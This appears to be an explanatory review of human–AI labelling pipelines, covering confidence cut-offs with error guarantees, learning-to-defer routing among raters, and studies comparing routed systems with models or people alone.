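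|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of news articles | 37.7% | 17.8% | 3.0% | 13.8% | 4.1% |
| Stance on global warming | 24.8% | 62.5% | 10.1% | 28.1% | 4.6% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 50.4% | 7.1% | 18.1% | 3.8% |

The last column gives the error rate that 95% of 1,000 repetitions stayed under. The fixed rule exceeded the 5% limit on two tasks and was stricter than necessary on the third, so a developer could not have relied on "above 90%" as a cut-off for a new task. PAC labels stayed within the limit each time, but the savings on text were modest. The method saved 59.6% of the expert labels on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, with an older image classifier.

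The guarantee holds for any confidence score, even a useless one, but the amount of expert labelling saved depends on how well the score ranks items. Candès and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the model is always wrong but confident on one group of items and always right but unsure on the other. If the confident errors make up more than 5% of the set, the cut-off has to be so strict that experts label every item the model got right. If they make up less than 5%, the method can leave all of them in the final labels.

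Better confidence scores let more items skip expert review. When Candès and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o's confidence separately for groups of news sources, the share of articles that needed no expert rose from 13.7% to 16.7%. When they trained a router to choose between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each article, together with a new confidence score, the share rose to 41.6%, compared with 13.8% and 8.4% for the two models alone.

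### Two cut-offs with a guarantee

*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to two cut-offs, with a slower model rather than a non-expert at the middle level. A fast language model labels the items with the highest confidence. A reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of steps before answering, labels those with intermediate confidence, and people label the rest. The confidence score is the average probability of the tokens in the model's answer.

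To set the cut-offs, HyPAC runs both models on a calibration set, a random sample set aside for this purpose. It obtains each item's gold label with probability 0.9 and counts each observed error as 1/0.9 errors to make up for those in the unlabelled items. For each pair of cut-offs on a grid, it computes the average error and its upper confidence bound, and discards the pair if the bound exceeds the tolerance. It then picks the cheapest remaining pair.

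Zeng and colleagues used a 5% tolerance and two small open models, the fast and reasoning versions of Qwen3-4B. They repeated each experiment 100 times. HyPAC's average error was between 3.3% and 4.5%, and it saved 46% to 86% of the cost of having people label everything. The last column gives the best result for PAC labels with one model, one cut-off and people.

| Benchmark | Reasoning model alone: right | HyPAC: saved | Best single cut-off: saved |
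|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 81.6% | 49.4% | 49.0% |
| Zebra-Logic (logic puzzles) | 89.0% | 46.1% | 45.4% |
| MATH-L5 (hard mathematics) | 94.7% | 72.6% | 63.0% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 96.0% | 78.5% | 70.9% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 97.6% | 86.5% | 75.3% |

The additional cut-off saved 8 to 11 points on the last three benchmarks and less than one point on the others. On MMLU-Redux the reasoning model was less than 2 points more accurate than the fast one, so sending items to it helped little.

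Savings were also highest on the tasks that needed people least. On MATH-500 and HumanEval+, the reasoning model alone was already within the 5% tolerance. HyPAC still used human labels there because the calibration set wasn't enough to confirm this. With 300 calibration items and an observed error rate of 4%, the upper bound on the true error rate is about 6%.

Several assumptions affect how far the savings would carry over to a real labelling job. One is that human labels are always correct, so HyPAC counts no error on items that go to a person. If people take 30% of the items and are right 97% of the time, they add 0.9 percentage points of error that the bound leaves out. At 80% accuracy they add 6 points, which is more than the whole tolerance. A developer who wants non-experts in the system has to treat them as the middle level and have them label the calibration set too, so that the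 bound includes their mistakes. Both HyPAC and PAC labels could handle this in principle, but neither paper tested it with people. Candès and colleagues do mention non-expert annotators as one possible source of cheap labels.

Zeng and colleagues priced a human label at 32,768 tokens, the longest response they allowed a model to write. In a variant that used commercial prices, that many output tokens from the cheaper reasoning model cost about 0.2 yuan, or three US cents. An expert charges far more. At realistic prices, the model's work would cost almost nothing by comparison, and the saving on each set would approach the share of items that no person labels. The percentage savings would rise, but the case for having a fast model would weaken, since the developer could run the reasoning model on everything.

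The reported savings are also calculated only on the test items. HyPAC used 300 of the 500 items in MATH-500 for calibration, with gold labels for about 270, and the 78.5% saving applies to the other 200. Including calibration, people did the equivalent of roughly 320 labels out of 500, so the saving over the whole set was a little over a third. In a job with 50,000 items, the same calibration set would hardly affect the saving. A later section covers full costs.

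The guarantee depends on Zeng and colleagues' assumption that the more expensive source is more accurate in every band of the confidence score. A source can be more accurate overall without meeting this condition. If the assumption is false, loosening a cut-off could lower the error rate, and the argument for trying many cut-offs on one sample to produce PAC labels would fail.

Even with the assumption, that argument doesn't carry over cleanly from one cut-off to two. With one cut-off, the error rate crosses 5% at a single point, but with two it does so along a whole frontier of pairs. In HyPAC's proof, the search runs from the loosest pair towards the strictest and stops at the first one that passes. Each unsafe pair it tries could pass by luck, and these chances can add up to more than the promised 5%. PAC labels and cascaded selective evaluation avoid this by searching from strictest to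 loosest and stopping at the first failure.

The results fit this concern. On MMLU-Redux, HyPAC's error was 4.09% with a spread of 0.94. If the spread is one standard deviation and the errors are roughly bell-shaped, the error exceeded 5% in about one run in six, while the guarantee allows one in twenty. Zeng and colleagues report that with the simple bound, which their main experiments used, the share of runs over the limit was occasionally above 5%. They attribute this to the bound being exact only for large samples. Of the exact bounds they tried, one adapted from betting strategies gave the best savings.

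### Whole-set and kept-item limits

PAC labels and HyPAC limit the error rate of the finished set, in which expert labels dilute the model's mistakes. The labels that the model keeps can be much worse than the limit suggests. If people are always right, every error is on a kept item, and

highest permitted kept-item error rate = tolerated error rate / coverage

If the model labels half the items, a 5% error limit over the whole set allows up to 10% of its labels to be wrong. On the political-bias task above, PAC labels left 13.8% of the articles to GPT-4o, so the same limit allows up to 36% of those to be mislabeled.

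Under the fixed rule in that experiment, the error rate across the whole set was much lower than the rate among the labels GPT-4o kept. On political bias, 3.0% of the whole set was wrong, well within the limit. But all those errors were among the 17.8% of articles that GPT-4o kept, where it had stated more than 90% confidence, so about one in six kept labels was wrong. By the same calculation, 16% of kept labels were wrong for stance on global warming and 14% for misinformation.

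*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for bounding the error rate among items whose model labels are kept. Suppose the model mislabels 100 of 500 calibration items. It should then mislabel about 200 of 1,000 new items. If 10% of the 100 known errors lie above a given confidence level, about 10% of the 200 new errors, or 20, should too. If 400 new items lie above that level, the estimated error rate among them is 20/400, or 5%. The method finds the lowest confidence level at which this estimate is within the limit and keeps everything above it.

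The language model Qwen3-32B was wrong on 21.4% of the questions in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. With a 10% limit on errors among the answers it kept, the method kept 72.4% of the model's answers, and 10.0% of those were wrong. On ImageNet, where a weaker model was wrong on 40.4% of the photographs, the method kept only 29.9% of the answers.

This guarantee holds on average over many repetitions, but a developer usually labels a dataset only once. In 1,000 repetitions on MMLU with 1,000 calibration items, the kept-item error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 48.3% of runs, though nine runs in ten stayed under 11.4%. With ten calibration items, nine runs in ten stayed under 21.4%. A developer who needs the limit to hold in her own run can use cascaded selective evaluation or Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, both of which limit the kept-item error rate with high probability but keep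 somewhat fewer answers. In the same comparison on MMLU, Geifman and El-Yaniv's method kept 64.7% of the answers, and 7.6% of those were wrong.

Huang and colleagues also ran PAC labels on ImageNet with the weaker model. In one setting, 12.9% of the kept labels were wrong. Their notation for the settings is ambiguous, but the numbers fit a 5% limit on errors across the whole set, since the method kept labels for about 37% of the photographs, and the wrong ones made up about 4.8% of all photographs. Their own method, which had a 5% limit on errors among the kept labels, got 5.0% wrong but accepted only 26% of the model's correct labels, compared with 54% for PAC labels.

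The whole-set limit is enough for a developer who only cares how many labels in the finished set are wrong. It isn't enough if she will use the kept items separately, or if they differ in kind from the referred ones. Similarly, a kept-item limit can hold overall but be exceeded within one group of items. In Huang and colleagues' MMLU experiment, this happened with the machine learning questions. Running the procedure separately for each subject fixed the problem, but this requires gold labels from every subject.

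Strict limits need a lot of gold labels. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of kept labels are wrong, a developer has to check 299 randomly chosen kept items and find no errors, because a model that was wrong 1% of the time would label 299 items without a mistake just under 5% of the time. If the model keeps half the items, she would have to draw about 600 to get 299 kept ones. *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling* (Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that even seemingly bad models can label a reasonable share of a dataset accurately, but that the amount of human-labelled data needed to find the cut-off can be "potentially prohibitive". The gold labels must also come from the same pool as the items the system will label, so a cut-off carries no guarantee if the mix of items changes.

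## How does a system learn whom to send an item to?

A cut-off on the model's confidence score takes no account of how well the person does on the items she receives. Learning to defer, the alternative that Madras and colleagues proposed, takes this into account item by item. (Papers on the subject call any such person an "expert", so the experts in their titles may be crowd workers or even simulations. "Rater" is a safer word.)

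### Training the model and the referral rule together

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the formulation on which much later work builds. It needs a set of training items, each with a gold label *y* and the label *m* that the rater gave. The system has two parts: a classifier *h*, which gives item *x* a label, and a rejector *r*, which is 1 if the item goes to the rater and 0 if the model keeps it. The loss of the combined system is

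system loss = average of { [*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*] × [*r*(*x*) = 0] + [*m* ≠ *y*] × [*r*(*x*) = 1] }

A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The first product counts the model's mistakes on kept items and the second counts the rater's mistakes on referred items, so the system loss is the error rate of the routed system.

The best possible rule is therefore to refer an item when the rater's chance of being right on it is at least as high as the probability of the model's top label. This is the break-even rule from the discussion of cut-offs with a free rater, except that the rater's accuracy now varies from item to item.

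Developers can't train a network on this loss directly. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. But a tiny change in the weights usually changes no decision, so the error count stays the same, and occasionally it flips an item from right to wrong, so the count jumps. The loss therefore has no slope to follow, and minimizing it in other ways is computationally hard.

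Mozannar and Sontag's substitute treats "refer" as one more label. With *K* labels, the network produces *K* + 1 scores, and the standard softmax formula turns each score *g* into a positive share, so that the shares sum to 1:

share of output *k* = exp(*g*_k) / (sum of exp(*g*) over all *K* + 1 outputs)

The substitute loss on one item is then

loss = −ln(share of the gold label) − [*m* = *y*] × ln(share of "refer")

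The first term is the ordinary loss for training a classifier, and it is small when the gold label has a large share. The second term applies only if the rater got this item right, and it is small when "refer" has a large share. In use, the system chooses the output with the largest share. If that is "refer", the item goes to the rater.

The algae sentence has the gold label "accurate". Suppose the network's scores are 0.7 for "accurate", 0 for "inaccurate" and 1.1 for "refer", which give shares of about 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. If the rater also marked the sentence accurate, the loss is −ln(1/3) − ln(1/2) = 1.10 + 0.69 = 1.79. If she marked it inaccurate, the second term drops out and the loss is 1.10. The table shows which way one training step moves each score.

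| Output | Share | Step if the rater was right | Step if the rater was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| accurate | 1/3 | up by 1/3 | up by 2/3 |
| inaccurate | 1/6 | down by 1/3 | down by 1/6 |
| refer | 1/2 | no change | down by 1/2 |

The steps are relative because the developer chooses the step size. A rater's mistake lowers "refer", and her correct answers keep it up.

Over many similar items these pushes balance. If the rater is right on a fraction *a* of them, the share for "refer" settles at *a*/(1 + *a*), and the share for each label settles at its true probability divided by (1 + *a*). Suppose sentences of this kind are accurate 60% of the time and the rater is right 75% of the time. The shares settle at 0.34 for "accurate", 0.23 for "inaccurate" and 0.43 for "refer", so the system refers the sentence. If the rater is right only 55% of the time, they settle at 0.39, 0.26 and 0.35, and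 the model keeps it. The system therefore learns to compare the model with the rater during training, without anyone setting a cut-off.

### Does joint training help?

A developer can make the same comparison more simply by training a classifier as usual, training a second model to predict whether the rater will be right, and sending each item to the classifier or the rater, whichever has the higher estimated chance of being right. With unlimited data and flexible enough models, this also reaches the best rule.

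The argument for joint training is that real models are limited, so if the rater is excellent on half of the items, the classifier should spend its capacity on the other half. Mozannar and Sontag built an artificial example with two groups of items, a rater who handled one group as well as possible, and models that could only draw straight boundaries. Joint training beat separate training by an average of 6.4 points of accuracy over 200 trials, but only when the classifier's term in the loss gave no weight to items that the rater got right. With the unmodified loss, joint training did no better.

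Their experiments on real data gave smaller gains. On a version of the CIFAR-10 photographs with about 50 human labels per image, they simulated a typical rater, who was right 95.2% of the time, and assumed that her answers were available for only 5,000 images. The jointly trained system was right on 96.3% of images and the separately trained one on 95.1%. The joint system classified only 52% of the images itself, compared with 79% for the separate one, so it used more than twice as many human labels to gain 1.2 points. This is unsurprising when the loss doesn't penalize referrals.

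On a set of tweets that people had labeled as hate speech, offensive or neither, the two approaches performed about equally well. But the separately trained system widened the gap in false-alarm rates between tweets in African-American English and other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone, 0.03 for a simulated rater who was equally accurate on both groups, and 0.449 when the system combined the classifier and the rater. A router can correctly judge who is more accurate on each item and still concentrate one kind of mistake on one group.

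### Several raters with different skills and prices

Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2023), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, extended the method to *J* raters by giving each her own "refer" output. The network now has *K* + *J* scores, and the loss on one item has one term per rater:

loss = −ln(share of the gold label) − sum over raters *j* of [*m*_j = *y*] × ln(share of "refer to *j*")

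Here *m*_j is rater *j*'s label. The best rule keeps the item with the model if the model's top label is more likely to be right than any rater's, and otherwise sends it to the rater most likely to be right.

This rule ignores prices, so an expert who is slightly better than everyone else would get every referred item. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) use a more general loss, in which sending an item to rater *j* has a cost *c*_j that can vary by rater and item. The developer can set *c*_j to 1 if the rater is wrong and 0 if she is right, then add her fee divided by the cost of a mistake. With the earlier prices of $1 for a non-expert, $6 for an expert and $20 for a mistake, the fees add 0.05 and 0.30. If the model is right on 65% of similar items, the non-expert on 76% and the expert on 97%, the expected costs are 0.35, 0.29 and 0.33, so the item goes to the non-expert.

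Mao and colleagues also study a two-stage version, in which the labelling model already exists and stays fixed, and the developer trains only the router. This suits a developer who uses a large language model through a commercial interface, since she can't retrain it jointly with the router.

With several raters, an error in one rater's share can distort the estimated accuracy of another. Verma and colleagues showed that dividing a rater's share by the total share of the ordinary labels gives her estimated accuracy. Suppose two raters are each right 80% of the time. Their shares should settle at about 0.31 each and the labels' total at about 0.38, which gives 0.80 for both. If the network overstates the first rater's share at 0.40 and takes the difference from the labels, the second rater's estimate rises to 1.05, which is impossible for a probability. Verma and colleagues' alternative loss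 trains a separate yes-or-no prediction for each rater. This keeps the estimates between 0 and 1 and independent of one another, though the researchers found trade-offs between the two losses in practice.

Adding raters can also make the whole system less accurate. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, trained a small image classifier on ImageNet and gradually added simulated dog specialists. Each specialist was right 85% of the time on its own five breeds and 75% on other dogs, and guessed on everything else. As they added specialists, the accuracy of both the classifier and the whole system fell, even though a router can always ignore a rater who doesn't help.

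The cause is the divisor in the shares, which was 1 + *a* with one rater. With several raters, it is 1 plus the sum of their accuracies. In the algae example, the gap between the shares of "accurate" and "inaccurate" is 0.11 with one rater who is right 75% of the time. With ten such raters it is 0.02, which makes it much harder for the network to learn to tell the two labels apart. To fix this, Liu and colleagues count only one rater per training item, the one with the highest current score among those who got it right.

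### What the theorems promise

Much of this literature consists of proofs that a substitute loss is "consistent", meaning that a rule with the lowest possible substitute loss also has the lowest possible system loss. Mozannar and Sontag proved this for one rater, and Verma and colleagues for several.

A loss that is not consistent can fail badly. Mozannar and Sontag adapted the loss of Madras and colleagues to tasks with more than two labels and showed that the adapted loss was not consistent. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the system trained with it never referred anything. The classifier's loss on the training images fell towards zero while the rater's stayed constant, so referring always looked worse.

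But "lowest possible" in the basic theorem means lowest among all possible functions, with unlimited data. In practice, a network can represent only some functions, and a developer has a few hundred or a few thousand items. Mao and colleagues therefore study two further guarantees for a given family of models. One of them, realizable consistency, means that if some router in the family makes the system's loss exactly zero, training will find such a router. The losses of Mozannar and Sontag and of Verma and colleagues lack this property. It is a useful check on a loss, but a labelling job whose raters are right 75% of the time is unlikely to have a router with zero loss.

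The other guarantee is a bound that doesn't depend on unlimited data. If the substitute loss is within some distance of the best the family can do, the system loss is within a related distance of its own best, after a correction that may not vanish. The developer can't learn from either guarantee how many labelled items she needs, whether her raters will stay as accurate as they were during training, or whether the gold labels are right. Liu and colleagues used Verma and colleagues' loss, which is consistent, and found that adding raters made the system worse.

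### Few answers, limited hours and queues

Verma and colleagues' method needs every rater to label every training item. With nine raters and 1,000 items, that takes 9,000 labels before the system routes anything, and a new rater would have to label all 1,000 items.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, need only one rater's label per item. They train a single model to predict, from the item and the rater's identity, whether the rater will be right. What the model learns about one rater can inform its predictions for others who have labeled few items.

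Alves and colleagues also limited how many items each person can take, so the best choice for one item depends on the others. Suppose two raters can take one item each. Rater A would be right on item 1 with probability 0.95 and on item 2 with probability 0.90. Rater B's chances are 0.94 and 0.60. A router that handles the items one at a time gives item 1 to A and is left with B for item 2, for an expected 1.55 correct labels. Swapping them gives 1.84. Their system solves for the best assignment of the whole batch. The developer sets the limits at run time, so a change in the work schedule needs no retraining.

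In simulated fraud detection with teams of nine analysts, their method lowered the average cost of mistakes by 8.4% compared with other methods. The researchers used synthetic analysts because they could not find a large public dataset with several people's decisions on the same cases.

Alves and colleagues also object to joint training because a classifier that has learned to neglect the items people usually take will do badly on those items when people are unavailable. This problem is serious where raters work shifts, and it is a reason to train the model and the router separately even if joint training scores slightly better in a test.

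A workload limit caps how many items people get, but items may still arrive faster than people can handle them. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models a stream of questions to a language model, with experts who work through a queue. Each referral costs the price of the label plus the cost of the extra waiting it causes for later items. The paper shows that the best policy is still to refer items when the model's confidence is below a cut-off, but the cut-off changes with the length of the queue and the time left. If a label costs $6, a mistake costs $20 and the experts are always right (as the paper assumes), the cut-off is 0.70 when a referral causes no waiting. If the queue is long enough to add $4 in waiting costs, the cut-off drops to 0.50.

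Their system starts without gold labels and learns the model's accuracy at each confidence level from the experts' answers. It gets an expert's answer only for items it refers, and only once they reach the front of the queue. If the model's first three answers at some confidence level happened to be right, a simple average would put its accuracy there at 100%. The system would then keep every later item at that level and never get another label that could correct the estimate. The algorithm avoids this by using the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the reviews so far. By their formula, with 50,000 questions in total, that estimate is only about 1% after three right answers out of three, and about 88% after 100 out of 100.

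In simulations on mathematics and medical questions, taking the queue into account helped only when questions could arrive faster than experts answered them. The method assumes that the model's accuracy at each confidence level never changes. If accuracy falls at a level the system no longer refers to experts, the system will receive no labels that reveal the drop.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) allows the pool of raters to change from item to item and each rater's reliability to drift. After each decision, the system learns only whether the chosen model or rater was right, so it occasionally picks one at random to learn about the others. Under the paper's assumptions, which include a simple linear router, the average extra loss per item compared with the best fixed router shrinks in proportion to one over the cube root of the number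 of items, so it halves when there are eight times as many items. The method is hard to apply to a labelling job where nobody checks the items the model keeps, because the system needs to learn whether the model's labels on those items were right.

### Choosing a rater without training

Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, route items without training a router. They use conformal prediction, which turns the model's output into a set of plausible labels. They use a sample of gold-labelled items to determine how inclusive the sets must be to contain the right label with a chosen probability, say 95%. If the set has one label, the model labels the item. If it has several, the item goes to the rater who has been most accurate at telling those labels apart.

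Suppose raters choose among "accurate", "inaccurate" and "cannot be checked", and the model has ruled out only "accurate". Rater A is right on 85% of all items but often confuses the other two labels. The system therefore sends the item to Rater B, who is right on only 70% of all items but tells those two labels apart 90% of the time.

The method needs a modest record of each rater's past labels, and adding or removing a rater requires no other change. Bary and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 photographs with human labels and on pictures of skin lesions with nine simulated raters. It reached accuracy comparable to that of trained routers while using up to 91.3% fewer labels per rater. The researchers also identify the amounts of data at which trained routers become the better choice on CIFAR-10.

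With only two labels, however, the method cannot match raters to items. Any set with more than one label then contains both, so each rater's accuracy on the plausible labels is just her overall accuracy, and every referred item would go to the same person. For the 2,000 sentences marked accurate or inaccurate, the method would only help decide when to refer a sentence.

### When should a non-expert's item go to an expert?

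In a three-level system, once the non-expert has answered, the developer also decides whether to ask an expert. By then she has paid for the non-expert's answer and knows what it is. If a mistake costs $20, a $6 expert review is worth buying only if the expert is at least 30 percentage points more likely to be right than the current label.

One signal is whether the non-expert and the model agree. Suppose the model is right on 65% of such items, the non-expert is right on 75%, and their mistakes are independent. When they agree, which happens 57.5% of the time, the shared label is right 85% of the time. When they disagree, the non-expert's label is right only 62% of the time. An expert who is right 97% of the time is worth paying for only when they disagree. In practice, though, their mistakes are not independent, and an assisted non-expert has seen the model's own search results and quotes,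 so her agreement is weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

*Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a deployed system for moderating short videos that uses this signal. The system accepts the model's label if the model is highly confident and otherwise asks one annotator. If the annotator agrees with the model, the label stands; if not, another annotator joins and the majority decides. The developers decided against replacing the extra annotators with more models because a second or third model usually repeats the first one's label.

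*Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a design for transcribing historical documents, relies more heavily on agreement between models. Two teams, each made up of two models and a person, transcribe each document. The person settles conflicts between the team's models, and a final reviewer settles differences between the teams. If both models in both teams make the same mistake, the final reviewer sees no difference and the mistake can go uncorrected.

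The non-expert's own confidence is even easier to collect, because she only has to state it. But there is little evidence that it would work, since even agreement among three raters was a weak signal in Shi and colleagues' data.

All of these signals mix two kinds of uncertainty. Some items are uncertain because nobody has found the answer yet, and others because qualified people disagree about it. An expert's label helps with the first kind, but for the second it is close to a random draw from the range of expert opinion. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, proposes a way to separate the two.

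The language model first predicts how a pool of experts would split over the labels. A small regression, fitted to expert labels that the developer already has, estimates how far to trust that prediction and expresses the trust as a number of labels. A trust of 5 means that the prediction counts as much as five real expert labels. Adding the real labels for the item gives a combined estimate of the split, with a total weight of trust plus labels. With two labels and an estimated share *p* for one of them, the variance of the estimate is *p*(1 − *p*) / (total weight + 1). Here are three invented items:

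| Item | Predicted split | Trust | Expert labels so far | Combined split | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50/50 | 5 | 20, split 10 to 10 | 50/50 | 0.010 |
| B | 50/50 | 5 | none | 50/50 | 0.042 |
| C | 80/20 | 2 | none | 80/20 | 0.053 |

An ordinary uncertainty score looks only at the combined split, so it puts A and B level and C last. The variance reverses the order. Experts really are divided on A, and a twenty-first label would change almost nothing, while on C the prediction rests on very little. (Lail's main score is a related quantity from information theory, but in his simulations the variance captured about 98% of the gain.)

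Lail used 500 imaginary weighted dice, whose true probabilities are known exactly, to test whether a judge's ignorance can be separated from the randomness of the outcome. The judge, GPT-5.6-terra, had to predict rolls from descriptions of varying usefulness. The ignorance estimate had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the judge's actual error and 0.08 with the true randomness of the dice. The judge's stated confidence was close to useless, averaging 91 out of 100 for dice whose descriptions contained no information and 15 for the dice with the most informative descriptions, on which its predictions were almost perfect.

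The test on real disagreement used 3,113 sentence pairs, each with labels from 100 annotators. When experts labeled a tenth of the items, choosing those items by estimated ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing them by total uncertainty. But choosing the items with the fewest labels did about as well, removing 14.3 units of error against 15.0 for estimated ignorance. The estimated trust was nearly the same for every pair, so the method was in effect counting labels. In a routing system, most referred items arrive with no expert labels, so a count can't rank them. The ranking then depends entirely on the trust estimate, which has not yet been tested on real data.

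No published experiment appears to have compared a system in which a model, assisted non-experts and experts each settle some of the items with simpler arrangements. Candès and colleagues come close in theory, with a router that chooses among several cheap sources, which could include human annotators of varying skill, and leaves the remaining items to experts. Training minimises the expected labelling cost, including the expert labels still needed, so the router can prefer a less accurate source to one that is often right but gives poor confidence scores. Their experiment routed between two language models.

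### When is it worth training a router?

Li (2026) directly tested a trained router against a plain cut-off in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*. Li fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters to read reports of medical trials and decide whether an outcome had increased, decreased or not changed significantly. In an analysis registered before testing, Li passed a share of the 1,218 test questions to a larger general model, Gemma 4 31B, and compared choosing the questions where the small model's top probability was lowest with choosing them by a rule fitted on separate data.

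| Share passed on | Lowest top probability: right | Learned rule: right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.35% | 93.35% |
| 20% | 91.71% | 91.63% |
| 30% | 89.66% | 89.66% |
| 50% | 87.68% | 87.77% |

The test detected no difference at any rate, and the margins of error rule out a gain or loss of more than about half a point. The small model alone was 92.69% accurate.

This is good evidence about one situation, but most labelling jobs are in a different one. The second source was another model, weaker than the small model, that answered 87.5% of the questions correctly. It was right on only 37 questions that the small model got wrong, and wrong on 100 that the small model got right. No routing rule could have gained much from 37 questions, and the data for fitting a rule would have contained similarly few such cases to learn from.

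People tend to differ more from a model than another model does. In Shi and colleagues' data, exactly one of the two sources was right on about 28% of items, so a sample of 500 gold-labelled items would contain about 140 from which a router could learn which source to prefer. That may be enough to learn a simple rule about one group of raters, but it is very little for learning the strengths of nine individuals. The routers that Shi and colleagues trained on safety tasks failed, on average, to beat the better single source.

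Training therefore makes most sense when raters have distinct skills that an item's content can predict, when they stay long enough for the system to learn those skills, and when the developer already has many of their past answers with gold labels. A medical service with a fixed panel of specialists might meet all three conditions. A crowd platform, where most raters label a few dozen items and leave, meets none of them, so a cut-off is the better starting point.

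Routing can also be improved without a model of each rater, for example by using the labelling model's reasoning while it is still being written. *Trace-Aware Routing for Cost-Effective Human–AI Collaborative Labeling*, an ICML 2026 paper, describes a router for the task of judging whether generated images match their descriptions. The router checks the reasoning after each step and sends the item to a person as soon as review seems necessary, which saves the computation for the remaining steps. It allocates a fixed budget of human labels using a score for how likely the model and a person are to disagree. According to the paper's abstract, the method consistently improved accuracy over several alternatives at the same budget. This fits with Shi and colleagues' finding that their trained confidence score lost most of its ability to rank answers when it could not use the model's reasoning.

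People can also write the rules themselves. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022), participants chose keywords for which they would trust a toxicity model. To choose them, they searched comments from an online forum by keyword, and in some versions they saw how the model had labelled the results. The system then acted on a comment only if it contained a chosen keyword and the model labelled it toxic. The rules depend on an item's content and not on the model's confidence, so they could in principle exclude a topic on which the model is confidently wrong. They need no gold labels, and a moderator can read them.

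Lai and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 240 crowd workers. When the model was trained on comments from the same community, combining it with the workers' rules gave more precise toxicity verdicts than either the model or keyword rules alone. When the model was trained on different data, the combination still did better than the model alone, but worse than keyword rules alone.

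## Is a routed system more accurate than the model or the people alone?

A routed system can be more accurate, but so far by a small margin. The baseline is whichever is more accurate alone, the model or the people, since a developer who only wants accuracy could use that source for everything. Three studies compared routing between language models and crowd raters with this baseline. They aren't independent, because Rishub Jain, one of the first authors of the earliest, also led the other two.

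| Study | Items scored | People alone | Model alone | Routed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 1,918 | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | 952 | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Shi and colleagues, with Sonnet | 3,163 | 64.6% | 67.0% | 67.9% |

In every row, the people worked without AI help, and their answer is the most common verdict among several raters. The table makes routing look better than the studies do. The third row combines eight datasets, and on four of them the routed system did worse than the model or the people alone, whichever was better.

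### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

Jain and colleagues had 475 people from Prolific check the 1,918 Gemini sentences. The researchers had screened this pool for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. Raters could research each sentence online, and each sentence received about 5.5 ratings. Sentences with tied votes counted as "inaccurate".

The model was more accurate overall, but on the 280 sentences where its confidence score was 0.62 or lower, the people's majority vote was right on 71.3% (about 200) and the model on 60.5% (about 169). Using the people's answers for those sentences adds about 30 right answers, which raises accuracy on the whole set by 1.6 points, to 89.3%.

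The people were also less accurate than usual on these sentences, by about 9 points, but the model's accuracy dropped by 27 points, and routing gained from the difference. If the people's accuracy had also dropped by 27 points, they would have been right on about 53% of the referred sentences, and routing would have made the labels worse.

The gain over the model alone was statistically significant (p = 0.012), but the test does not correct for choosing the cut-off on these same sentences.

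### The most a router can gain

Shi and colleagues have names for the two kinds of disagreement that affect accuracy. The opportunity is the share of items that the people get right and the model gets wrong, and the risk is the reverse. Here is how all 3,957 of their items divide between unassisted people and Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
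| People wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

The top row adds up to the people's accuracy, 62.5%, and the left column to Sonnet's, 65.3%. A perfect router fails only on the 22.0% in the bottom right corner. Write *b* for the share that both get right, *O* for the opportunity and *R* for the risk. The people's accuracy is then *b* + *O*, the model's is *b* + *R*, and the perfect router's is *b* + *O* + *R*. Its gain over the better single source is

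(*b* + *O* + *R*) − max(*b* + *O*, *b* + *R*) = *O* + *R* − max(*O*, *R*) = min(*O*, *R*)

The most a router can gain is therefore the smaller of the opportunity and the risk. That is the opportunity (here 12.7 points) if the model is more accurate than the people, and the risk if the people are more accurate.

A developer can't work out this ceiling from the two accuracy figures alone, because it also depends on how often the two sources fail on the same items. Two sources that are each right 65% of the time have a ceiling of zero if they always fail together, and of 35 points if they never do. Sonnet and the people were in between. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the people would have been right on 62.5% of the items Sonnet got wrong, and the opportunity would have been 21.7%. They were right on 36.7% of those items.

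The accuracy figures give the difference between risk and opportunity, because *R* − *O* is the model's accuracy minus the people's. The further the people are behind, the more harmful referrals a router has to avoid for each helpful one. The opportunity also can't exceed the model's error rate, so it shrinks as models improve. On the fact-lookup questions in this study, the opportunity was 10.0 points for Sonnet, which was 81.2% accurate, and 4.1 points for Gemini 3 Flash, which was 89.2% accurate.

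### Four questions out of 952

Xu and colleagues tested whether the gain on fact-checking carries over to other kinds of judgement. They assembled 1,886 items from nine sources, including graduate-level science questions, reading comprehension on long stories, reasoning puzzles, fact lookup and three sets of transcripts in which an AI system may be deceiving someone. The model was GPT-5-mini, and each item also received three to five answers from a pool of 420 people on Prolific. The researchers excluded one source from the routing tests because the model was right on 98.3% of its questions, so there was almost nothing to correct. They fitted the rescaling curves and cut-offs on 634 of the remaining items and measured accuracy on the other 952.

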